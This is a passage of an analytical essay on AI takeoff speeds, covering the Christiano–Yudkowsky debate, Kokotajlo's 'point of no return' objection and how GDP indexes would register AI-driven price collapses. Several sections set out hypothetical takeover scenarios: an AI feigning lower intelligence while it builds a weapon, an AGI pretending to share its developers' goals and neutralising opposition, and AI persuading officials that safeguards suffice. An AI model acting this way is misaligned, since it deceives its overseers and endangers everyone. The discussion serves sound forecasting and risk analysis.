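Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement when they discussed how long an AI would need to "foom", Yudkowsky's word for improving itself at runaway speed. Both accepted that an AI able to foom in two years would exist before one that could do it in two hours. Christiano thought it would exist years earlier, and his natural guess was that the time needed halves every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the slower AI would have about 13 years in which to foom first. Yudkowsky wasn't sure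 that the two AIs would be even two years apart.

Even a two-year foom could be a fast takeoff by the doubling criterion. In a comment on the exchange, Christiano said that if takeoff is fast, the most likely reason is that investment in AI research never rises much above 1% of the economy. AI could then improve smoothly but remain too small a part of the economy to double output before becoming transformative.

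### Hidden abilities and unsold prototypes

An AI with its own aims might hide what it can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity. It has an IQ of 200, needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do so, and doubles its IQ every six months. Its best plan is to pretend to be less intelligent for the year it takes to reach 800. Growth would be lower than expected during that year, and then everything would happen at once.

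Concealment can make a takeoff more abrupt, but concealment alone probably can't keep output flat for long. Weaker AI systems, which don't yet understand enough to hide anything, could already have been raising output for years. An AI can also hide its ability to build weapons while continuing to write contracts and software. It might have to keep doing this work, because its owners would notice if it suddenly stopped being useful.

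Yudkowsky's other reason is that prototypes are far ahead of products, and he expects the AI that ends the world to be a research prototype. Christiano said he didn't believe in a "weird powerful prototype" that goes straight from doing nothing to having an enormous impact. He argued that if one prototype could end the world without warning, others should turn into products worth $100 billion a year without warning. Yudkowsky can reply that regulation would stop the products but not the catastrophe, though his argument from prototypes would then depend on his argument from regulation.

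Heavy investment in AI wouldn't reassure him either. Someone might spend $1 billion on the crucial design before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if the whole industry was spending $1 trillion. He said AlphaGo came from a team of about 15 people while other companies were spending billions to improve other kinds of software. Christiano thought this was unlikely for AGI because most machine learning work uses the same methods, so money spent on one application helps the others.

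Yudkowsky also doubted that investors have enough foresight to smooth out AI's effects. Markets were falling that week because of the Chinese property company Evergrande's troubles, which he had read about several weeks earlier. He saw no reason to expect investors to fund every profitable use of AI as soon as it became possible if traders were this slow to react to public news. Christiano pointed out that the market had dropped only 1.5% over the last few days, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks.

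### What would have proved either of them wrong

Christiano said he would be wrong if a human gatekeeper became the main bottleneck in AI research, so that AI never made the whole effort twice as productive. He said he would also be wrong if "all hell" broke loose in 2025, meaning something like machines enclosing the sun to collect its energy, not just things feeling crazy.

In the "crazy" scenario he imagined, Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chipmakers would bid up the price of everything they needed, and investors would put a significant share of world output into AI. Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled out trillions in AI spending and revenue. He also expected bureaucracy to stop such spending from adding much to GDP, and noted that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in value without much effect on housing or steel.

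Christiano suggested a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year "before doom". He thought this very likely, while Yudkowsky thought growth that fast would be hard to reach. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth from a pandemic recovery, and he said that 10% growth from widespread AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. They didn't settle the terms, partly because Yudkowsky could win only after everyone had died.

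Such a bet would have been an imperfect test of the doubling criterion. On path B, described earlier, growth reaches 10% but takeoff is still fast, so Christiano could have won the bet and been wrong about takeoff. They later found that they disagreed on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given date, but that question is about what AI can do and has little to do with output.

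### Bensinger's list of conditions

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who took part in the discussions, summarised why Yudkowsky would think a slow takeoff much less than 30% likely. His argument was that too many things have to go right:

- It must be possible to build AI that can double the economy before the world ends.
- That AI must not speed up research so much that superintelligence arrives within four years.
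- Superintelligence must not arrive within those four years for some other reason.
- Researchers must choose to develop the useful AI first.
- People must then use it to make large gains in many parts of the economy.
- Regulators must let them.

Yudkowsky appears to have endorsed this summary. If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of being met and they are independent, the chance of meeting all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. That chance rises to 80% if the conditions always hold or fail together, and could be as low as zero if they conflict.

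The last three conditions probably make one another more likely. AI that could obviously make trillions of dollars would attract researchers and businesses, and would give governments a strong reason to relax their rules. The second and third conditions both become likely if superintelligence is very hard to build. These connections make a slow takeoff more probable than the product of the conditions' separate probabilities.

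But the first two conditions are hard to meet together. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to transform the economy quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, would be so capable that running it with more computing power could make it foom. A slow takeoff would then need about four years in which AI is strong enough to double output but too weak to improve itself much. Whether that is possible is the most important disagreement behind the list, more so than the number of conditions.

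The list also makes slow takeoff look less likely by treating everything else as the default. Yudkowsky had accused Christiano of doing the reverse in his essay. Fast takeoff also has conditions, including a one-year doubling of world output, which may never happen if AI kills everyone first, so a low probability of slow takeoff doesn't imply a correspondingly high probability of fast takeoff.

### Short timelines and the probability of a fast takeoff

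In late 2021, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%, before he raised it to the 40–50% mentioned earlier. Kokotajlo gave about 70% for a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense, but about 85% if the doubling of world output was the test, for Bensinger's reasons. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's own figures would be 80% for fast, 5% for slow and 15% for something else. On Metaculus, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, forecasters gave Christiano's statement a 69% chance of being true in 2022, after a fall of about four points following the debate. (The 57% given earlier is a reading from a different time.)

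A simpler argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's thresholds. In a discussion around the release of OpenAI's o3 model, a commenter argued that superintelligence would make world output double in a year or less. A slow takeoff would therefore require weaker AI to spread through the economy for long enough to double output first, and there isn't time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away.

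The table shows how fast output would have to grow for takeoff to be slow, assuming it has grown 3% a year until now.

| Years until the first one-year doubling begins | Average yearly growth needed until then |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 1 | 83% |

By this reasoning, someone who starts to expect superintelligence in three years instead of fifteen should become much more confident of a fast takeoff, even if they still expect AI to improve as smoothly. Christiano had accepted part of this in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked him about a world that ended less than four years after things began to feel crazy. Christiano said that in that case, important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed.

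The weakest step in the argument is the inference that superintelligence would lead to a one-year doubling of output. If a superintelligence needed several years to build power stations, mines and factories, output might double over four years before it first doubled within one. Takeoff would then count as slow even if superintelligence arrived next year, because the criterion doesn't require weaker AI to produce the four-year doubling.

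Another commenter thought the world was close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, using the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia as a very rough measure of the wealth AI was creating. If that value kept doubling or tripling every year, takeoff would be slow, and if it quadrupled every year, takeoff would be fast. This matches the dividing line found earlier for AI output, although a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, not what the world has produced. The commenter also suspected that a truly sudden takeoff would never appear in GDP figures, because the figures would be obsolete before anyone collected them.

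## The objection that control could be lost before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo's objection to the doubling criterion rests on a much weaker assumption than Yudkowsky's forecast, which requires an AI so powerful that it has no use for the human economy. AI could improve gradually and earn its makers a great deal of money, and people could still lose the ability to steer it before world output speeds up. Anyone relying on growth figures for a warning would then get it too late to act.

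Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines the "point of no return" as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. No AI has to be in charge of anything by then. In one example, a developer still has a superhuman AI locked away, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will release their own versions before anyone can talk them out of it. In another, fairly weak AI systems are making so much money that nobody can get the political support to slow them down. In a third, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments and AI projects no longer listen to warnings. Kokotajlo adds that influence may be lost gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

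### Two effects with separate delays

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that nothing except AI is likely to speed up world growth in the next twenty years, so faster growth will come some time after the AI that causes it. The point of no return is also an effect of AI. Each effect requires its own set of capabilities and appears after its own delay.

Suppose that AI able to speed up growth arrives in year G and takes g years to show up in world output, while AI able to cause a point of no return arrives in year P and takes p years to do so. The point of no return comes first if

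P + p < G + g

For example, AI that could transform the economy might arrive in 2030 and take six years to spread, so that growth rises in 2036. If dangerous AI arrives in 2033 and needs only one year to reach the point of no return, control is lost in 2034, before growth rises, even though the useful AI arrived first.

Kokotajlo explained in a comment that by faster growth he means something like 9% a year or more. Growth could pass that threshold well before a four-year doubling, so even if his claim is wrong, the criterion could still show whether takeoff is slow or fast too late.

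The argument is strongest if AI spreads slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that it will take under three years, and a 50% chance that it will take under ten, to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, wrote that new technologies can even lower output at first. He quoted a growth textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on the costly reorganisation that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required before they paid off.

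According to Kokotajlo, Christiano replies that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then use each generation of AI in the months or years before a much better one appeared. This would shorten g, though it might also shorten p.

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together. That is a fair argument that output is an unreliable guide. But uncertainty about both dates doesn't favour either order, so he needs further reasons to think control would be lost first.

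### How control could go first

One reason is that taking power may be easier than transforming an economy. The necessary political or military skills might be easier to develop and worth paying for much sooner. An AI that costs a million dollars a day is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a single copy might be enough to run a political faction from behind the scenes. Speeding up the world economy also means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which takes longer than some wars and many political struggles. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

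Kokotajlo thinks an AI with its own aims might not need to seize anything, because neutralising its opposition would be enough. In 2020 he described that opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to support the many respected people already saying the method had worked. People who dismissed the risk could also use weaker AI tools to win the argument themselves.

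Governments might also hoard the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, much of the best AI research might never go on sale, so growth would stay low even though AI could raise it. Christiano doubted this, because the hoarder would need a very large lead to stay ahead of a country that used AI throughout its economy. Another commenter replied that a small lead might be enough if money couldn't buy faster progress, for instance because the top researchers were committed to their own project.

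AI persuasion could also lead to a loss of control by damaging public reasoning. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) predicts that defences will improve alongside AI persuasion and that collective reasoning will get somewhat but not massively worse. Even a modest decline could matter if governments were close to taking the risk seriously and it stopped them.

Finally, AI might speed up research so much that new tools appear faster than the economy can absorb them. By the time one generation of tools had raised growth above 3%, researchers would have built several better ones, any of which might be dangerous enough to end human control quickly. In this scenario, useful AI would come first, as Christiano argues, but people would lose control before it had time to double output.

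Kokotajlo also notes that in 2020 dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. Jones's argument about weak links also supports his view. One could object that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some of the useful ones should raise output first. Kokotajlo replies in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the version of his essay published with the Center on Long-Term Risk, that faster growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks. He finds it plausible that those tasks would include enough to cause at least one point of no return. Nobody has shown which tasks those are, so his reply establishes only that his view is possible.

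Kokotajlo asked Christiano for probabilities, and Christiano gave numbers that he said were made up on the spot. He put about 25% on a fast takeoff, which he defined as the one-year doubling starting before the four-year doubling finishes. (This confirms that he didn't mean the two doublings to overlap.) He gave about 10% to AI letting a small group take over the world before it had added enough value to speed up growth, and about 5% to hoarding. He gave perhaps a 50% chance to AI making influential people's beliefs worse at some point before growth accelerated, but that is a much weaker claim than a point of no return.

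Christiano also argued that the point of no return depends on whose ability to act is considered and what they could do. If only an extraordinary intervention could ever have changed the course of events, that point may have passed before anyone built advanced AI. Assuming unprecedented political will to deal with the problem, he thought annual growth would most likely exceed 100% before it was too late. He knew of no reasonable definition under which the point of no return was very likely to come before significant economic acceleration. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as being able to act. Kokotajlo's definition refers to a small group of worried people, who could lose their influence long before governments lost theirs.

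### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo cites the European conquest of much of the world as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already fairly clear by then whose culture and values would dominate, and that non-Europeans could do little to change it. The industrial revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

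Christiano once described a slow takeoff as the industrial revolution made 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. An AI equivalent of the conquests could then be over well before the growth figures showed anything unusual.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how quickly control could be lost, though Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer the Aztec empire. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés began the final assault on its capital in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. Smallpox had already killed many people on all sides. Cortés could start with a small force and a modest advantage and recruit the rest of his army, but only because the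 Aztecs had enemies nearby and were in the middle of an epidemic. After a critic stressed the role of disease, Kokotajlo added that such takeovers require existing disarray, which he thinks is fairly common.

Christiano disputed the economic half of the comparison. He argued that growth was already extraordinary by 1700, and supported this with population figures, mainly for individual European countries because he trusted those more than world totals. They give these yearly growth rates:

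| Period | World population | British population | Spanish population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18% | 0.39% | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.41% | 0.76% | 0.28% |

Kokotajlo answered that in his figures for world output, annual growth had exceeded 0.14% in several earlier periods, so an observer would first have noticed something new around 1700. Christiano replied that short bursts of growth are weak evidence, because populations rebound after disasters, but that sustaining 0.14% for 500 years was unusual. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

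Kokotajlo's output figures support Christiano when averaged over longer periods. World output grew by about 0.06% a year from the year 1 to 1000, 0.10% from 1000 to 1500 and 0.27% from 1500 to 1700, so the growth rate had quadrupled before the industrial revolution. But at 0.27% a year, output still took about 260 years to double, and growth in Spain, which conquered Mexico and Peru, hardly accelerated before 1700. The Aztecs had lost control by 1521, regardless of how fast Britain was growing.

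The data can't settle much more than this. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* points out that most long-run GDP figures come from a single source, the Maddison Project, which Christiano also used. Researchers also disagree about whether growth accelerated suddenly or gradually. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds it plausible that the industrial revolution was a sudden change of phase, while Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with growth that had been accelerating for thousands of years. Most of the conquests clearly came before the change if it was sudden, but happened while growth was already rising if it was gradual.

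By the end of the exchange, their views were close. Restating the case in modern terms, Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if American output doubled in 15 years, then again in seven, and things became obviously crazy during the seven-year doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a large gap between the point of no return and the acceleration of growth.

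### Five conditions instead of two doublings

Kokotajlo proposed a replacement for the doubling criterion. Takeoff is slower to the extent that the following are true in the period leading up to the first major point of no return:

- There are warning shots, meaning smaller failures of alignment that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
- The important AI systems are varied, rather than all being adapted copies of one model.
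- Many more people are very worried about the risk from AI.
- Many projects share in AI progress, instead of a few leading ones.
- The world is in general upheaval, with new technologies changing the strategic situation quickly.

These conditions are much closer than output to what people preparing for AI want to know. A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability, the condition that nobody builds a transformative system at a time when most influential people think one is very unlikely within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and later agreed that his list wasn't complete.

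The list includes no condition about time, however, so a takeoff that met every condition and lasted eight months would count as slow. The conditions can also conflict. For example, having many competing projects may produce more warning shots but make it harder to agree on a response to them. Kokotajlo considers it an advantage that his definition makes people ask whether some conditions might hold without others, but that possibility is also a reason to report them separately instead of combining them under the word "slow".

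### When the two definitions disagree

Kokotajlo tells two stories to show that the doubling criterion can give the opposite verdict to his own.

In one scenario, companies invent robots, self-driving cars and other valuable technologies, but these take years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable, research is visibly accelerating, and everyone is alarmed after many warning shots. Then someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and it neutralises its opposition before the older inventions have raised growth. Soon afterwards, AI research accelerates much more sharply, and by the time the robots and cars have spread through the whole economy, there are also swarms of microscopic machines. World growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30%.

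This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's conditions but fast by the doubling criterion, since four years of 3% growth raise output by less than 13%. AI could be incredibly profitable and still add little to growth. If AI sales rose from nothing to $3 trillion in three years in a $100 trillion world economy, they would add at most about one percentage point a year to growth.

In the other story, larger models trained for longer are smarter. A government joins with a leading technology company, takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AGI. It is poor at recognising and handling objects but better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, so it can't replace many workers. It still persuades the right officials that their safeguards are sufficient, and the point of no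 return passes soon afterwards. The economy then accelerates gradually because the AGI is expensive, computing power is scarce and the safeguards restrict it, so output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

This takeoff counts as slow under the doubling criterion, but the four-year doubling comes after control has been lost. How long the high price would delay growth depends on how fast the price falls. If it fell tenfold each year, it would reach $100 an hour in two years, but if it halved each year, that would take nearly seven. If the price falls quickly, scarce computing power and the safeguards are the main reasons growth would be spread over four years in this scenario.

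### Better measures and a weaker claim

Kokotajlo thought his conditions were probably correlated with a four-year doubling coming first, though not very strongly. A weak correlation may still be useful if nothing better is available, and world output can at least be measured. He answered that an imprecise definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of something else. That argument is persuasive for someone deciding how to prepare, but it is less helpful for a bet or a forecasting question, where people have to agree afterwards on who was right.

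Some substitutes for world output are just as precise. Christiano's use of country figures led Kokotajlo to agree that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, because growth would presumably accelerate there first. For example, if a country that produced a quarter of world output doubled its production in a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world output would rise by only 27%. But national output still depends on deployment, so most of Kokotajlo's objections apply to it too.

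He thought the market value of leading AI companies was a much better proxy than world output, because investors respond to what they expect AI to earn. Market value would reflect the alarm and excitement in his story about deployment lags. It might miss the government project with the expensive AGI, because the most important system there is not for sale.

About a year later, in a review of his own essay, Kokotajlo said he still stood by it and referred to it constantly. He thought most AI risk came from cases where the point of no return comes before growth accelerates, and that the focus on world output was distracting people from better measures. Christiano remained unconvinced. Kokotajlo took Christiano's objection to the historical precedent seriously and wished more people who shared Christiano's view would argue for it.

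The disagreement also affects how Kokotajlo and Christiano interpret ordinary growth figures. Kokotajlo says they both thought that AGI within about ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff, because growth showed no sign of speeding up in time for a slow one. Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded from this that AGI was further away, while Kokotajlo mostly concluded that takeoff would be fast.

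## How real output is computed when some prices collapse

Whether world output has doubled can depend on the formula statisticians use to add different goods together. The choice of formula hardly matters while relative prices stay similar. But AI could cut the price of some goods by 90% in a year, and output could then double that year under one formula but not under another.

### The formulas and a worked example

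To combine several goods, statisticians multiply each quantity by a price, so they have to decide which year's prices to use. Let p₀ and q₀ be a good's price and quantity in the first year, p₁ and q₁ its price and quantity in the second, and Σ a sum over all goods. The Laspeyres index compares the two years at early prices:

L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

The Paasche index compares them at late prices:

P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

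The Fisher index is their geometric mean:

F = √(L × P)

Suppose an economy produces only software and housing, and people spend half their money on each. The price of software then falls by 90%, and people buy ten times as much of it.

| | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Quantity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $1.00 | 50 | $0.10 | 500 |
| Housing | $1.00 | 50 | $1.00 | 50 |

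At early prices, output rises from $100 to $550, a factor of 5.5 (the Laspeyres index). At late prices, it rises from $55 to $100, a factor of 1.8 (the Paasche index). The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, √(5.5 × 1.82), or 3.2. So this is a one-year doubling by the Laspeyres and Fisher indexes but not by the Paasche index.

If we use early prices, we count all 500 units of software at a dollar each, although people bought most of them only because they were cheap. Using late prices instead means counting the original 50 units at ten cents each, although people paid a dollar for them.

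The result also depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. If they buy only 55 units of software at the new price, output rises by 5% at early prices, 0.9% at late prices and 2.9% by the Fisher index. The gain in output is much smaller, even though the technical advance is just as large. People save $44.50 on software, and output rises further only if the economy can produce more of something else for them to buy.

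### Chaining

A chained index calculates growth over short periods, using prices from around each period, and multiplies the results together. The table shows the result of splitting the fall in the price of software into equal steps, if people always spend half their money on software.

| Number of steps | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Paasche | Chained Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
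| 2 | 4.33 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 3.38 | 2.96 | 3.16 |

Chaining therefore makes the choice of formula matter much less if prices fall gradually and statisticians update their weights often enough. It helps less when prices collapse between updates.

The United States adopted chained Fisher indexes in 1996, according to *Estimating Methods* (2023), a guide from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP. An IMF manual also prefers the Fisher index but accepts chained Laspeyres indexes. In the software example, a country that updated its weights once a year would report growth of 216% with a chained Fisher index and 450% with a chained Laspeyres index.

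Chaining can mislead when prices fall and then recover. Suppose software returns to its original price and quantity in year 3. A chained Laspeyres index multiplies 5.5 by 0.55 and puts output at about three times its year 1 level, even though the economy is producing the same things as it did then. A chained Fisher index returns to one in this example. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the world standard for national accounts, still recommends annual chaining because technological progress rarely reverses. An AI price war followed by a chip shortage could be an exception.

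### Wentworth's claim about the least revolutionised goods

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He was puzzled that American real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960. He thought a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one at all.

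His explanation was that statisticians value past output at recent prices. In his example, people produce three units of apples and three of brass. Brass then becomes ten times cheaper, and they produce five times as much of it. Output triples at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones. He concluded that we can learn "basically-nothing" from smooth GDP growth about whether an AI takeoff would be smooth, because real GDP would still look smooth after a massive jump in AI.

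The main objection is that official statistics mostly aren't calculated this way. Wentworth acknowledged that the American series he was trying to explain is chained. A commenter, Bethel, pointed out that nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have adopted chaining. The Fisher index for the apples and brass is √(3 × 1.36), or 2.02, so the American method would show output doubling in one year, while Wentworth's calculation shows growth of 36%.

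Chaining also prevents later price changes from erasing a jump. Before 1996, American statisticians valued output at the prices of a single base year, which they moved forward about every five years, and BEA admits that this meant "rewriting economic history" each time. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, shows how much the base year could matter by calculating American growth in 1998 at the prices of different years:

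| Prices used | Growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

At 37.4% a year, output doubles in a little over two years, so anyone who applied the doubling criterion at 1970 prices might have thought the United States was already in a takeoff in 1998, mainly because computers had been so expensive in 1970. With chaining, growth in 1998 depends on the prices of 1997 and 1998, and choosing a different reference year doesn't change it.

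Wentworth replied that he had experimented with the chained method and found that his conclusion was much the same for long-run growth. Part of his claim does survive. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the rule that a chained index approximately follows:

growth of output = Σ (share of spending × growth of quantity)

A good can therefore improve enormously but add little to output if people spend little on it. In Whelan's data, the real output of computers grew by 60% a year from 1996 to 1998, but this added only 0.6 percentage points to annual GDP growth. Falling prices have also reduced agriculture's share of spending. Harford (2025) argues in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that if agricultural productivity doubled again tomorrow, GDP would barely change.

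But a good that becomes much cheaper doesn't always lose its share of spending. Between 1970 and 1998, information-processing equipment rose from 22% to 34% of American businesses' spending on equipment, even as its price collapsed. Whelan calculates that this equipment accounted for 63% of the growth in real equipment investment between 1980 and 1998. In that part of the economy, growth in chained output came mostly from the goods that had changed most. How AI affects measured output will similarly depend on whether people spend more or less on AI as it gets cheaper.

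Measuring output at old prices wouldn't solve the problem. Wentworth later said that output at 1960 prices is a poor measure of how much better off people are, though he thought it showed how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Trammell objects to fixed old prices by imagining that the oceans turn into orange juice. Output measured at the old price of orange juice would rise enormously, but the economy would not have been transformed in any important sense.

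### A basket with one cheap half

Another critic applied the same worry to Christiano's criterion. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a fixed basket much cheaper and barely changes the price of the other half. If the basket originally cost $100, it costs $55 when the first half becomes ten times cheaper and just over $50 when it becomes 10,000 times cheaper. So $100 buys 1.8 baskets in the first case and 2.0 in the second. Output seems almost the same in both, although the technology is far more extreme in the second.

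This follows from keeping the basket fixed. If people keep spending half their money on the goods that become cheaper, the Fisher index rises 3.2-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. If they hardly buy any more of those goods, the two cases look similar, but people's lives would also differ less than one would expect from the technology. Christiano's criterion doesn't specify an index, so a forecaster needs to choose one before betting on it.

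### Services that people get for free

A free AI assistant has no price, so it adds nothing directly to consumer spending in GDP, however useful it is. Other technologies raise the same problem. The GDP-B project (B for benefits) estimates the value of new and free goods by asking people what they would need to be paid to go without them. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would fix the standard problem of new goods if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions however rich they became, though even a perfect index can fail when those conditions don't hold.

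In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked American Facebook users whether they would give up the service for a month in return for a sum that varied from person to person. They enforced some of the choices, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In a separate survey about hypothetical choices, the median amount people wanted for giving up a service for a year was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps.

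The later GDP-B work estimated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. The figures for search engines and email are far larger, but they are less reliable because they come from hypothetical choices. They also can't simply be added together, since someone who lost one service would rely more on the others. A service adds to growth only while its value is increasing.

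In 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson used a similar method to estimate that American users of generative AI would want an average of $98 to give it up for a month, which implied a benefit of about $97 billion in 2024. That is around 0.3% of American GDP, far too little to affect whether output was doubling. In a $100 trillion world economy, free services could hide a doubling only if their value rose by about $100 trillion while other output did not grow.

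The new accounting standard would report the value of free services but leave the definition of GDP unchanged, according to a United Nations outline. Official output would therefore still exclude the benefits of these services, but a forecaster could use the extra figures for an alternative test.

### Lighting and the price of a fixed level of AI

Paid services cause a different problem, because their quality can improve while the price stays the same. Statisticians usually calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If an AI subscription costs $20 a month for two years while the model behind it becomes much better, dividing by an index based only on the subscription price shows no growth in what each customer receives.

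Statisticians try to adjust prices for changes in quality. The traditional method, according to BEA, compares the price of exactly the same product over time, which works poorly when products change quickly. The hedonic method instead estimates how much each characteristic, such as a computer's speed, contributes to the price. BEA began using hedonic indexes for computers in the 1980s and later introduced quality-adjusted indexes for semiconductors and software. But a computer's speed is easier to measure than the quality of legal advice or scientific reasoning.

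William Nordhaus's history of lighting, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), is the classic example of how much a price index can miss. Nordhaus measured the price of light instead of the prices of lamps, candles and fuel. A 100-watt bulb that burns for three hours a night produces about 1.5 million lumen-hours a year. Around 1800, that much light would have required about 17,000 candles, and an average worker would have had to work almost 1,000 hours to buy them. In the early 1990s, a worker using compact fluorescent bulbs could pay for the same light with about ten minutes' work.

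Nordhaus estimated that conventional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. That is an error of about 3.6% a year over almost two centuries. If people spent 1% of their money on light, correcting the error would add less than 0.04 percentage points to measured annual growth. Similar errors in many industries would matter much more, and so would a larger error in one fast-growing industry.

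AI could become such an industry. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks the price of the cheapest models able to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The price of processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) fell more than 280-fold, from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

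The table shows how large this effect could be under a chained index. Suppose the price of a given level of AI falls by 90% in a year, spending on AI stays the same, and the rest of the economy doesn't grow. If the price index captures the whole fall, and AI makes up a share s of final spending, total output is multiplied by 10^s.

| AI's share of final spending | Growth if the index captures the price fall | Growth if it misses the fall |
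|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 7.5% | 19% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |

If the price of AI kept falling tenfold every year, AI could by itself produce a four-year doubling of world output at 7.5% of final spending, and a one-year doubling at about 30%. How statisticians adjust AI prices for quality matters little while the industry is small, but it could determine whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast once AI makes up a large share of spending.

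The price of a fixed capability may be the wrong price to use, however. Many customers switch to the newest model and care little that last year's model has become nearly free. If they wouldn't pay much for ten times as much of the old model's output, counting that output as a tenfold gain overstates how much better off they are, while an index that ignores the improvement understates it.

### AI inside businesses and laboratories

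The calculation above covers AI that counts as final output, which excludes most business use of AI. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, another draft chapter of the new standard, treats cloud computing mainly as an input that businesses use to produce other things. After a consultation, the drafters proposed adding AI computing services to the cloud computing section, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

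Suppose an AI company sells $10 million of services to an accounting firm, which sells $100 million of audits to foreign clients. The AI company adds $10 million to GDP, and the accounting firm adds the other $90 million. The price of AI then falls tenfold, and the firm buys ten times as much but produces the same audits. Measured at the original prices:

| | AI company's value added | Accounting firm's value added | Total GDP |
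|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $90 million | $100 million |
| After | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

The AI company's real output has grown tenfold, but the accounting firm seems to contribute nothing because its real inputs have risen by $90 million. Total GDP hasn't changed, so correcting the price of AI only changes how GDP is divided between industries. If AI improves the audits, GDP should rise, but statisticians may miss the gain if their index doesn't adjust for quality.

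The value of models that a laboratory uses only for its own research is even harder to see, because there is no sale to show what they are worth. The United Nations draft values data assets that companies produce for themselves at their cost of production, and applies the same principle to original equipment designs. It groups AI with software. If a laboratory valued its internal models at cost, two systems that each cost $1 billion would enter the accounts at the same value, even if one could do the work of a thousand researchers and the other could do the work of ten.

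This makes output a poor guide to the prototypes that Yudkowsky worries about. Until the laboratory sold something or other firms used its discoveries, the accounts would mostly show its spending on chips, electricity and staff.

### Data centres and replacement chips

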